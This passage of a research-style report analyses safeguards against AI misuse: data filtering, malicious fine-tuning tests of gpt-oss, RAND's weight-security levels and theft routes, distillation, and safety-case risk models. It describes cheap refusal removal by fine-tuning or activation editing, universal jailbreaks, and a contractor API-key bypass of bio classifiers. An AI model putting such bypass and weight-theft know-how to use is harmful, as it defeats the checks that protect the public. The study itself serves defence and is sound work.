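They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help.

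The work of assembling a dataset and retraining the model should stop a novice working alone, and a specialist who could assemble the dataset would need the model less. But only one person has to do this work if they then share the dataset or the retrained model.

### What filtering can't do

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

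An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for a paper could read it without the model, so the model would add little. Their argument is less convincing for a novice, who may need the paper explained. The risk also depends on how well the model searches. Human experts find answers more easily in their own field than non-experts do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether large models also search better in fields they know.

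This weakness could be useful on a served model. A provider could train a filtered model and give it a library of sensitive papers only when the user is a vetted researcher.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues report that it has worked when developers removed whole areas of science, but not when they removed narrower topics. They leave open whether it can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, such as hacking. Fixing a security flaw takes much the same understanding of code as exploiting it. A model gets that understanding from ordinary programming text, so removing all such text would leave it unable to program.

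Filtering also does not teach a model to refuse. Other teams removed toxic and harmful writing from their training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general behaviour such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

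In the team's experiments, adding false biology to the training data protected the models no better than filtering alone. A language model rewrote the biology documents with errors, and training on these often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because even false biology made them better at guessing.

All of these models were small and much less capable than the leading open-weight ones. Larger models can learn more from each example, so they may need more thorough filtering. A developer also may not discover that a filter failed until training has finished, and would then have to pay to train the model again from the start.

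For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. The finished model still did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without those cuts. Halving a dataset is a weak form of filtering, since a fact that appeared in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500.

### Fine-tuning the model for misuse before release

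Developers need to know how dangerous an attacker could make the finished model, whatever they have done to its training data. They have often reported only how well the released version refuses harmful requests, which is little evidence of how a retrained copy would behave. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b for misuse before releasing it.

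OpenAI's researchers assumed a capable attacker with machine learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 hacking puzzles.

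The fine-tuned model is the one to measure, because the released model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. On one test that asks for long answers about how to create a biological threat, the released model refused to answer and scored zero, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human experts.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against OpenAI's o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
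| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
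| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |

*Results that Wallace and colleagues reported. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks.*

The extra training made little difference to how well the model hacked. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mainly through general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

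### Why OpenAI released the model

OpenAI gave two reasons for considering the release safe enough. Its internal advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological risk but wouldn't substantially advance what open models could do.

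The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models for misuse. Their worst case was probably closer to that of gpt-oss than the scores suggest.

It is harder to judge how far the model was from the High threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. One led OpenAI to correct a protocol test that overestimated models' performance. METR also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

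The margin may have been thin. OpenAI used o3 as its benchmark, but METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. A claim that gpt-oss is less capable than o3 is therefore only modestly reassuring.

OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations that could be carried out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Attackers might not need those resources themselves if a biology company extensively retrained gpt-oss for its own research and published the result, because anyone could start from that version.

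### Will later attackers do better?

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the tools of 2025, but people will be able to use the weights for as long as copies exist. An attacker in 2028 will have better training methods, datasets and software for connecting models to tools. A worst-case test therefore estimates only the worst case at the time of release.

The study gives some reason to take this seriously. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and a browser can improve without any change to the weights. Wallace and colleagues also list improvements they didn't try, such as more elaborate software that splits a task among several copies of the model, or further training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the additional methods they tried for hacking raised scores by at most four percentage points, so better tools may not make up for a model's general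 weakness.

An attacker in 2028 probably won't bother with gpt-oss, because better open models will be available. But defending the release on those grounds makes its safety depend on the existence of other models. As with severity ratings for jailbreaks, comparing each model only with the best one already available can hide a growing total risk. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider the absolute risk. A developer could allow for future tools by requiring its model to fall well below the danger threshold.

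### What other developers have published

Casper and colleagues, writing mainly about models released in 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a fine-tuning test like OpenAI's before release. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published its most advanced open models of that time without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

Developers have been similarly vague about filtering. By August 2025 several had mentioned removing harmful training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell a thorough filter from one like OpenAI's.

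Tse and colleagues describe the 2026 release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese developer Z.AI. Because the model's abilities could help both defenders and attackers, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This order gave defenders a head start and Z.AI a chance to stop before the weights were public. But Z.AI staff helped write the framework, so this is the developer's own account, and Tse and colleagues don't say whether the evaluations included fine-tuning for misuse or give their results.

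### Deciding whether to publish

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. They recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning, and setting a lower danger threshold than for a served model to allow for the lack of monitoring and bans.

They want developers to simulate many kinds of tampering and give outside auditors full access to the weights before release. Models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive testing, and those well behind would get a lighter check. Developers would repeat the relevant tests whenever they changed the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use. They also call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but advise developers not to rely on it alone.

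The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards or fine-tunes the model for misuse | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or offer an API while evaluation continues |
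| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

*Release decisions that Tse and colleagues recommend.*

The framework's weak point is the boundary between zones. It tells developers to weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and the setting against society's capacity to cope with misuse, but it leaves this to their overall judgement and doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers could test the same model and reach opposite decisions. Özcan and colleagues had described this situation in 2025, noting that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

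The yellow zone offers alternatives to fully open and fully closed release, but most of them work only while the developer holds something back. A staged release protects against misuse until the last stage, when the weights become public. Its value depends on what the developer learns at each stage and whether it is willing to stop if the findings are bad.

Researchers have also suggested ways to share most of a model while keeping control of it. A developer could publish some of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and that the model runs more slowly because the two parts must exchange data for every token. A developer could also release the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.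 A newer idea is to train dangerous abilities into separate modules and leave those out of the release, but researchers have so far done this only on a small scale.

If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only actions that others can take, because the developer no longer controls the model. For example, hosting sites can restrict who can download the weights, but this doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy.

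## What protects a closed model if its weights are stolen?

A stolen copy of a model has almost none of the protection that the served model has. The thief gets the weights, including the refusals the developer trained into them, but not the classifiers, account monitoring or bans.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, found that a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) to run the model. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than 50 cents for 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The architecture is harder for developers to keep secret than the weights, because it is much less information and more employees need to know it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

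The thief skips training, which is the expensive part of building a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

### How much do refusals slow a thief down?

To steal a leading model's weights, an attacker has to break into a well-defended company or get help from someone inside it. To run the model, they then need enough chips for weights that can take up terabytes, and they have to make the software work without the developer's help. A group that can do all this almost certainly has, or can hire, someone who can fine-tune a model.

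Fine-tuning away a stolen model's refusals is easier than stealing the model. Lermen and colleagues did it to a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. Even if fine-tuning the stolen model cost a hundred times as much, it would come to under $20,000, which is little to anyone who could carry out the theft. The thief may not even need to fine-tune, because having the weights also makes it possible to suppress refusals by editing the model's activations, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did. Refusals might therefore delay such an attacker by a few days.

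This argument assumes that the thief is also the user. A thief could instead post the weights online, where people with few technical skills could download them. These people can't fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so jailbreak resistance still has some value even without the provider. But they can try as many prompts as they like, with no classifier to get past and no account to lose. The protection also ends once one skilled person removes the refusals and shares the modified model.

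For a buyer with little computing power, the obstacle is the model's size. Holding one terabyte of weights in memory would take 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The buyer could rent the chips, or shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely, which would make it somewhat worse. Removing the refusals needn't take much more hardware than running the model, because the method Lermen and colleagues used trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The model's size will matter less as chips improve.

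A company might also interrupt a theft before all the weights are taken. Each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it, so having half the layers doesn't give a thief a model that works half as well. A thief with a tenth of the weights would have little more than clues about the architecture. One with 95% might be able to train replacements for the rest. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a model. The protection here comes from the missing weights, and the model's refusals add nothing to it.

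In independent tests, tamper-resistant training has so far withstood at most several hundred steps of further training. Filtering the training data would protect a stolen copy for longer, but the developer would be selling a model that knows less. Developers of most closed models therefore have to rely mainly on preventing the theft.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

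| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
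| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups carrying out standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states carrying out their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

*RAND's security levels. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.*

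The difference between SL4 and SL5 is mainly how much a state wants the weights. SL4 covers operations that leading institutions can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few that the most capable states prioritize. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the weights being large. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in under six hours. At one megabyte per second, it would take 23 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Answers to users are tiny by comparison, so the limit needn't interrupt ordinary service. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

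RAND lists 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing or extorting employees, getting an accomplice hired, compromising a supplier, tapping communications and breaking into a building. The tools can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

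Strong protection against one route of theft doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent software security could still lose its model if someone left a second copy on a less secure server. So many of RAND's measures reduce how many places hold the weights and how many people can access them. Some experts said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was neither feasible nor necessary.

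The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled employees could reasonably ignore all eight, which would leave it exposed to a state.

These scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and they are least reliable for the most dangerous attackers. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but not about states. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. States are hard to assess partly because most attacks by well-resourced states never become public, so known cases make them look less capable than they are.

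Serving a model makes its weights harder to protect. The safest place for the weights is a network with no outside connection, but a provider has to keep a copy on machines that answer users' prompts over the internet. RAND's SL5 requires full isolation except for serving users, and RAND says more research is needed on how to do that at SL5.

### What Anthropic promises, and against whom

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how much security the company thinks models need as they become more dangerous. The July version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

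| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its current protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
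| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Research into extreme security, and AI monitoring of critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

*Security against theft and insiders at three of Anthropic's capability thresholds.*

At the two higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry but doesn't commit to reaching it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. That may be right about competition between developers, but Anthropic's stolen weights would be just as useful to a state even if every rival's security were equally poor.

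Anthropic calls its current protections the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The standard's security measures were meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal weights, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees. They were also meant to protect against state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not against states that design an attack specifically for Anthropic.

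In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a state. The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, even those with no link to a state.

Anthropic was concerned about a large number of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and judged this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees would be able to steal a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk.

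The comparison is reasonable if thieves keep what they steal. A universal jailbreak can spread across the internet in a day, while a state or criminal group that worked hard to get a model may prefer not to share it. But a single employee could steal the weights, and anyone who has them could make them public with one upload. The number of potential thieves affects how likely a theft is, but not how many people could end up with the model. A theft would also do more lasting damage, because Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights.

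Insiders remain a difficult problem even under the narrower standard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on one of the company's regular risk assessments, points out that after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive computer clusters. An employee might avoid detection by working where activity isn't monitored.

### Is security improving fast enough?

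In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic describes a broad programme to harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its model weights and training. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In the public roadmap, Anthropic doesn't give the whole list or say which of RAND's security levels the improvements would achieve.

The target date for this goal may be too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is the highest threshold in its policy, and at that threshold it recommends SL4 security for the industry. The company expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the target date for this one is several months later.

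In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security and planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic mostly used the prototype to measure how much productivity its staff would lose. It put less work into the physical security such a system would need, so the project is better evidence about lost productivity than about whether the system would stop a spy.

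A second project, called inference verification, checks that the model's output came from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect manipulation, but it could also make some thefts harder, because a thief who hid weights in ordinary-looking answers to get them out would need those answers to pass the check.

Anthropic says it can't promise any specific level of protection against future attackers. Other developers don't appear to be far ahead. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of security at AI companies, puts leading developers at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Outsiders can't easily check such a rating because publishing detailed security measures would help attackers.

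### Known thefts and leaks

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that the weights of a leading closed model were stolen. The closest cases are the leak of Meta's language model online in early 2023 and the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, which the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. RAND counts one of these, and arguably both, as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of the time.

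The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups that target organisations over long periods remain undiscovered for years. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. Anthropic's (2026) policy proposal for regulating advanced AI classes unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident, alongside malicious changes to them.

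In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Such know-how could help a rival train a similar model without stealing the weights. RAND has since extended its framework to cover know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it. RAND considers know-how harder to protect than weights because it isn't all in one place.

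Someone can also gain access to an unguarded model without stealing its weights or using a jailbreak, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could access for about two weeks without classifiers blocking dangerous biology.

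Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights. The contractors were using the model on Anthropic's machines, so they lost it when the company cut them off. If they had copied the weights, they would have kept the model however quickly Anthropic fixed the flaw.

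### Distillation: copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This produces new weights that imitate the original model, often imperfectly. Distillation demands more of the rival than running stolen weights does, because the rival still needs a model to start from and the computing power to train it.

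RAND's 38 routes include distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to recover the weights themselves from a model's responses. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, both in 2024 and for the future.

Jailbreak robustness doesn't prevent distillation because the questions a rival uses to collect training data can be ordinary. A rival who wants a better programming assistant can ask for help with programming, which no refusal or classifier should block. Any single request may look like one from a paying customer, but the volume of requests reveals the rival.

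RAND therefore recommends limiting how much output anyone can get from a model with one set of credentials. If a provider allowed each account 10,000 answers a month, a rival that wanted ten million would need 1,000 accounts to collect them in a month, or about 84 to collect them in a year. A lower limit would force the rival to open more accounts, but it would also affect businesses that legitimately send millions of requests. The provider therefore also has to look for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or prompts that follow the same template. It would look for similar signs if someone used many accounts to search for a jailbreak.

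Developers haven't always treated distillation as a safety problem. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect models under its lower security standard from distillation, because it judged that those models weren't yet capable enough to be dangerous. It said distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

The provider's safeguards mostly don't carry over to the copy. The provider's classifiers and account monitoring aren't part of the answers the rival collects, so the rival doesn't get them. Refusals carry over only if the rival's training data contains them. A rival who asks ordinary questions will collect few refusals and can delete those, and training only on helpful answers can weaken the rival model's existing tendency to refuse. Whether the copy is safe to release depends on the safeguards its new developer adds.

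The original model's safeguards can still limit what a rival's copy learns from its answers. If the provider's classifiers block detailed answers about making a pathogen, those answers never reach the rival's training data. Blocking answers, like filtering training data, should work better for specific facts than for skills such as hacking. However, the rival may have the same material from other sources.

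## How would a developer show that its safeguards are enough?

To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer can combine its test results for refusals, classifiers and security into a safety case, since good results alone don't settle the question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. If a model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm, the developer only has to demonstrate that. If it is capable enough, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent attackers from getting that help.

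*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the harder kind of safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The developer must defend the claim that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year. The assumed attacker is a novice working alone with less than $30,000.

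### Measuring the effort

Experts write a set of harmful requests covering what the novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how long they take. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as useful as an unguarded model's answer. This gives each red-teamer a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Constantly banning red-teamers would interrupt their work, so the developer tests bans separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their total for each ban they would have received. Another team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

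The shape of the curve matters because a real project may need far more answers than the test includes. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, the winners each needed at least 33 hours to get eight answers. If every answer took fresh work, 300 answers would take more than 1,200 hours. With a universal jailbreak, the 292 answers after the first eight might take little more time than typing the questions.

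The most important assumption here is that the red-teamers are at least as good at getting past safeguards as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people for that skill, paying them large bonuses for success, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. They also propose letting red-teamers start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often can't do.

These precautions should produce a team better than a typical novice. But a novice can borrow the best published technique, so the team also has to keep up with the best outsider. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the team search forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and keep searching after release.

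### From effort to expected harm

The next step is to estimate how many attackers the extra work would stop. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the limit.

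The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. An attacker who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests to a model without safeguards. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, a figure taken from the red-team results. The attacker then has the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards as after r/Q days without them.

Suppose a project needs 300 requests at five a day, so it takes 60 days with an unguarded model, and safeguards add 90 days. Ten people try each year. Those who finish have a 10% chance of success, and those who give up early have none. If 30% would persist for 60 days but only 5% for 150, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 0.3 to 0.05 per year. If the project would take 250 days without AI and 2% would persist that long, the expected number without AI is 0.02 per year. The model's uplift is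 therefore 0.03 successes per year with safeguards and 0.28 without them, or one extra success about every 33 years instead of every three and a half.

This result depends mainly on the attackers' patience, which no red team can measure. If 15% of them would persist for 150 days, the same safeguards give an uplift of 0.13, or one extra success about every eight years. Clymer and colleagues would get these figures by surveying experts. They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is more useful than no model.

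They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, only more slowly. Real attackers can break a request into harmless-looking parts or take it to another company's model, and then the measured delay overstates the protection. A developer can allow for some of this by choosing cautious figures, but if every figure is cautious, the result may be false alarms that burden developers needlessly.

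### Responding when the estimate worsens

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, and the red team keeps testing it. If a new jailbreak raises the forecast above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed months to finish their projects, so a one-month response was fast enough. The three-month figure comes from the example settings and would be different for another kind of attack.

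The argument at this stage depends on the developer responding before the harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues say that their case doesn't work well for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days, including some cyberattacks. Even for slow projects, the developer has to both discover the jailbreak and deal with it within the three months. Discovery takes longer when someone keeps a jailbreak secret, and Anthropic has found that repairs take longer than it hoped. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic for one that becomes well known.

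The case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues argue that they will, based on the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That judgement is reasonable for a lone novice, but a state that stole the weights would have both. A developer would need a separate argument about theft, and the red-team results would contribute almost nothing to it.

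### Does severe harm need a chain of successful steps?

OpenAI published a summary of its internal safeguards report for GPT-5.6, but no estimate of expected harm. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a series of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the series, so someone who gets past one barrier should fail at a later one.

OpenAI claims that in cybersecurity, an attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn of the conversation needs a separate jailbreak. That depends on what happens after a jailbreak fails. Suppose an attack takes 50 turns and each jailbreak works 90% of the time. If one failure forces the attacker to start over, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of runs will succeed, and the attacker will need about 194 runs on average. The number of runs needed then grows exponentially with the number of turns. But if the attacker can retry just the failed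 turn, the whole attack takes about 56 tries on average, and that number grows only in proportion to the attack's length. A ban is somewhere in between, because the attacker loses the account but keeps the code and notes from earlier turns.

OpenAI's own testing gives the argument some support. Even before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, they stopped about 88% of the CyberGym runs in which its best automated jailbreak would otherwise have succeeded. If a task took 200 tool calls and a single block ended it, the safeguards could have achieved this with just a 1% chance of catching each call, independently of the others.

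But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks that kept working through long hacking tasks, so the length of the tasks gave little protection. OpenAI's claim holds for attackers who need a new jailbreak at each step, but not for those who have one that works at every step. Zhu and colleagues also warn that developers can't count on the jailbreak making the model less capable.

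The argument is stronger in biology. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages, so frequent refusals or bans would cause real delays. The attacker also has to do laboratory work between questions, which a jailbreak can't replace. The universal jailbreaks that OpenAI reports from AISI's testing were all in cybersecurity.

### When barriers fail together

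Even a small overlap in the attacks that barriers miss limits how much protection extra barriers can add. In the table below, each barrier lets through 10% of attacks. The middle column assumes that one attack in 100 uses a technique that defeats every barrier, and that the barriers stop or miss the rest independently of one another. In the last column, any attack that gets past one barrier gets past them all.

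| Number of barriers | Independent failures | 1% of attacks defeat every barrier | All barriers miss the same attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 10% |

*Share of attacks that get through, with illustrative figures.*

If the barriers fail independently, a fourth one cuts successful attacks by 90%. If 1% of attacks get past every barrier, however many there are, the fourth cuts successful attacks by less than a tenth, and a fifth makes almost no difference. The developer would then do better to look for the weakness the barriers share.

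The middle column is probably still too optimistic, because attackers learn from each other. If someone publishes the technique that defeats every barrier, far more than 1% of attackers will soon use it. The barriers could therefore look nearly independent in testing and then fail together after release.

Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters for prompts and answers, along with checks on the model's reasoning and internal activity. They compare this to an aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine. But a shared weakness could defeat several barriers at once, just as contaminated fuel can stop every engine. Barriers are more likely to share a weakness if they read the same text or if developers trained them on similar examples.

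Identity checks and limits on new accounts don't depend on reading the prompt, so clever wording shouldn't weaken them. But someone who steals the model's weights can bypass them, along with every other safeguard on the provider's servers.

A developer can measure how much its barriers' weaknesses overlap by running the attacks that get past one against the others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has separate scores for the biology refusals and the monitors, but doesn't report how often the same prompt gets past both.

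### The cheapest of four routes

All these barriers are on one route, and an attacker may have others. Suppose someone wants a certain amount of dangerous help and can get it by jailbreaking a served model, using a fine-tuning service, running an open-weight model, or stealing a closed model's weights. The prices in this example are all invented, and they include labour and the expense of making up for a less capable model.

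| Situation | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model | Theft | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $5 million | $2,000 |
| Provider strengthens its jailbreak defences | $50,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 | $5 million | $8,000 |
| Provider also closes its fine-tuning service | $50,000 | Closed | $15,000 | $5 million | $15,000 |
| Someone releases a better open-weight model | $50,000 | Closed | $3,000 | $5 million | $3,000 |

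*An illustrative attacker's options as defences and models change.*

The stronger defences raise the price of a jailbreak by $48,000, but the attacker's cost rises by only $6,000, because fine-tuning is now cheaper than a jailbreak. Making jailbreaks harder still would not raise the attacker's cost until the provider dealt with fine-tuning. Once the provider closes its fine-tuning service, the attacker's cheapest option is the open-weight model. When a better open-weight model comes out, the attacker's cost falls to only $1,000 more than at the start, although none of the provider's defences has become weaker.

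The most practical way around a developer's safeguards depends on the attacker. A novice may be unable to fine-tune a model, so a jailbreak might be their only option until someone else shares a modified open-weight model. A state might prefer theft because it wants the whole model and doesn't want the provider to see its prompts. Some served models are also much easier to jailbreak than others.

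Better open-weight models also make a developer's safety case easier to defend. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant. In the earlier example, that risk was 0.02 successes per year. If a new open-weight model raised it to 0.25, the developer's assistant would add much less risk, and perhaps none. The developer could truthfully report a smaller uplift even though the world had become more dangerous. Ratings of jailbreak severity have the same problem because they also depend on a baseline.

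### How long do safeguards buy time?

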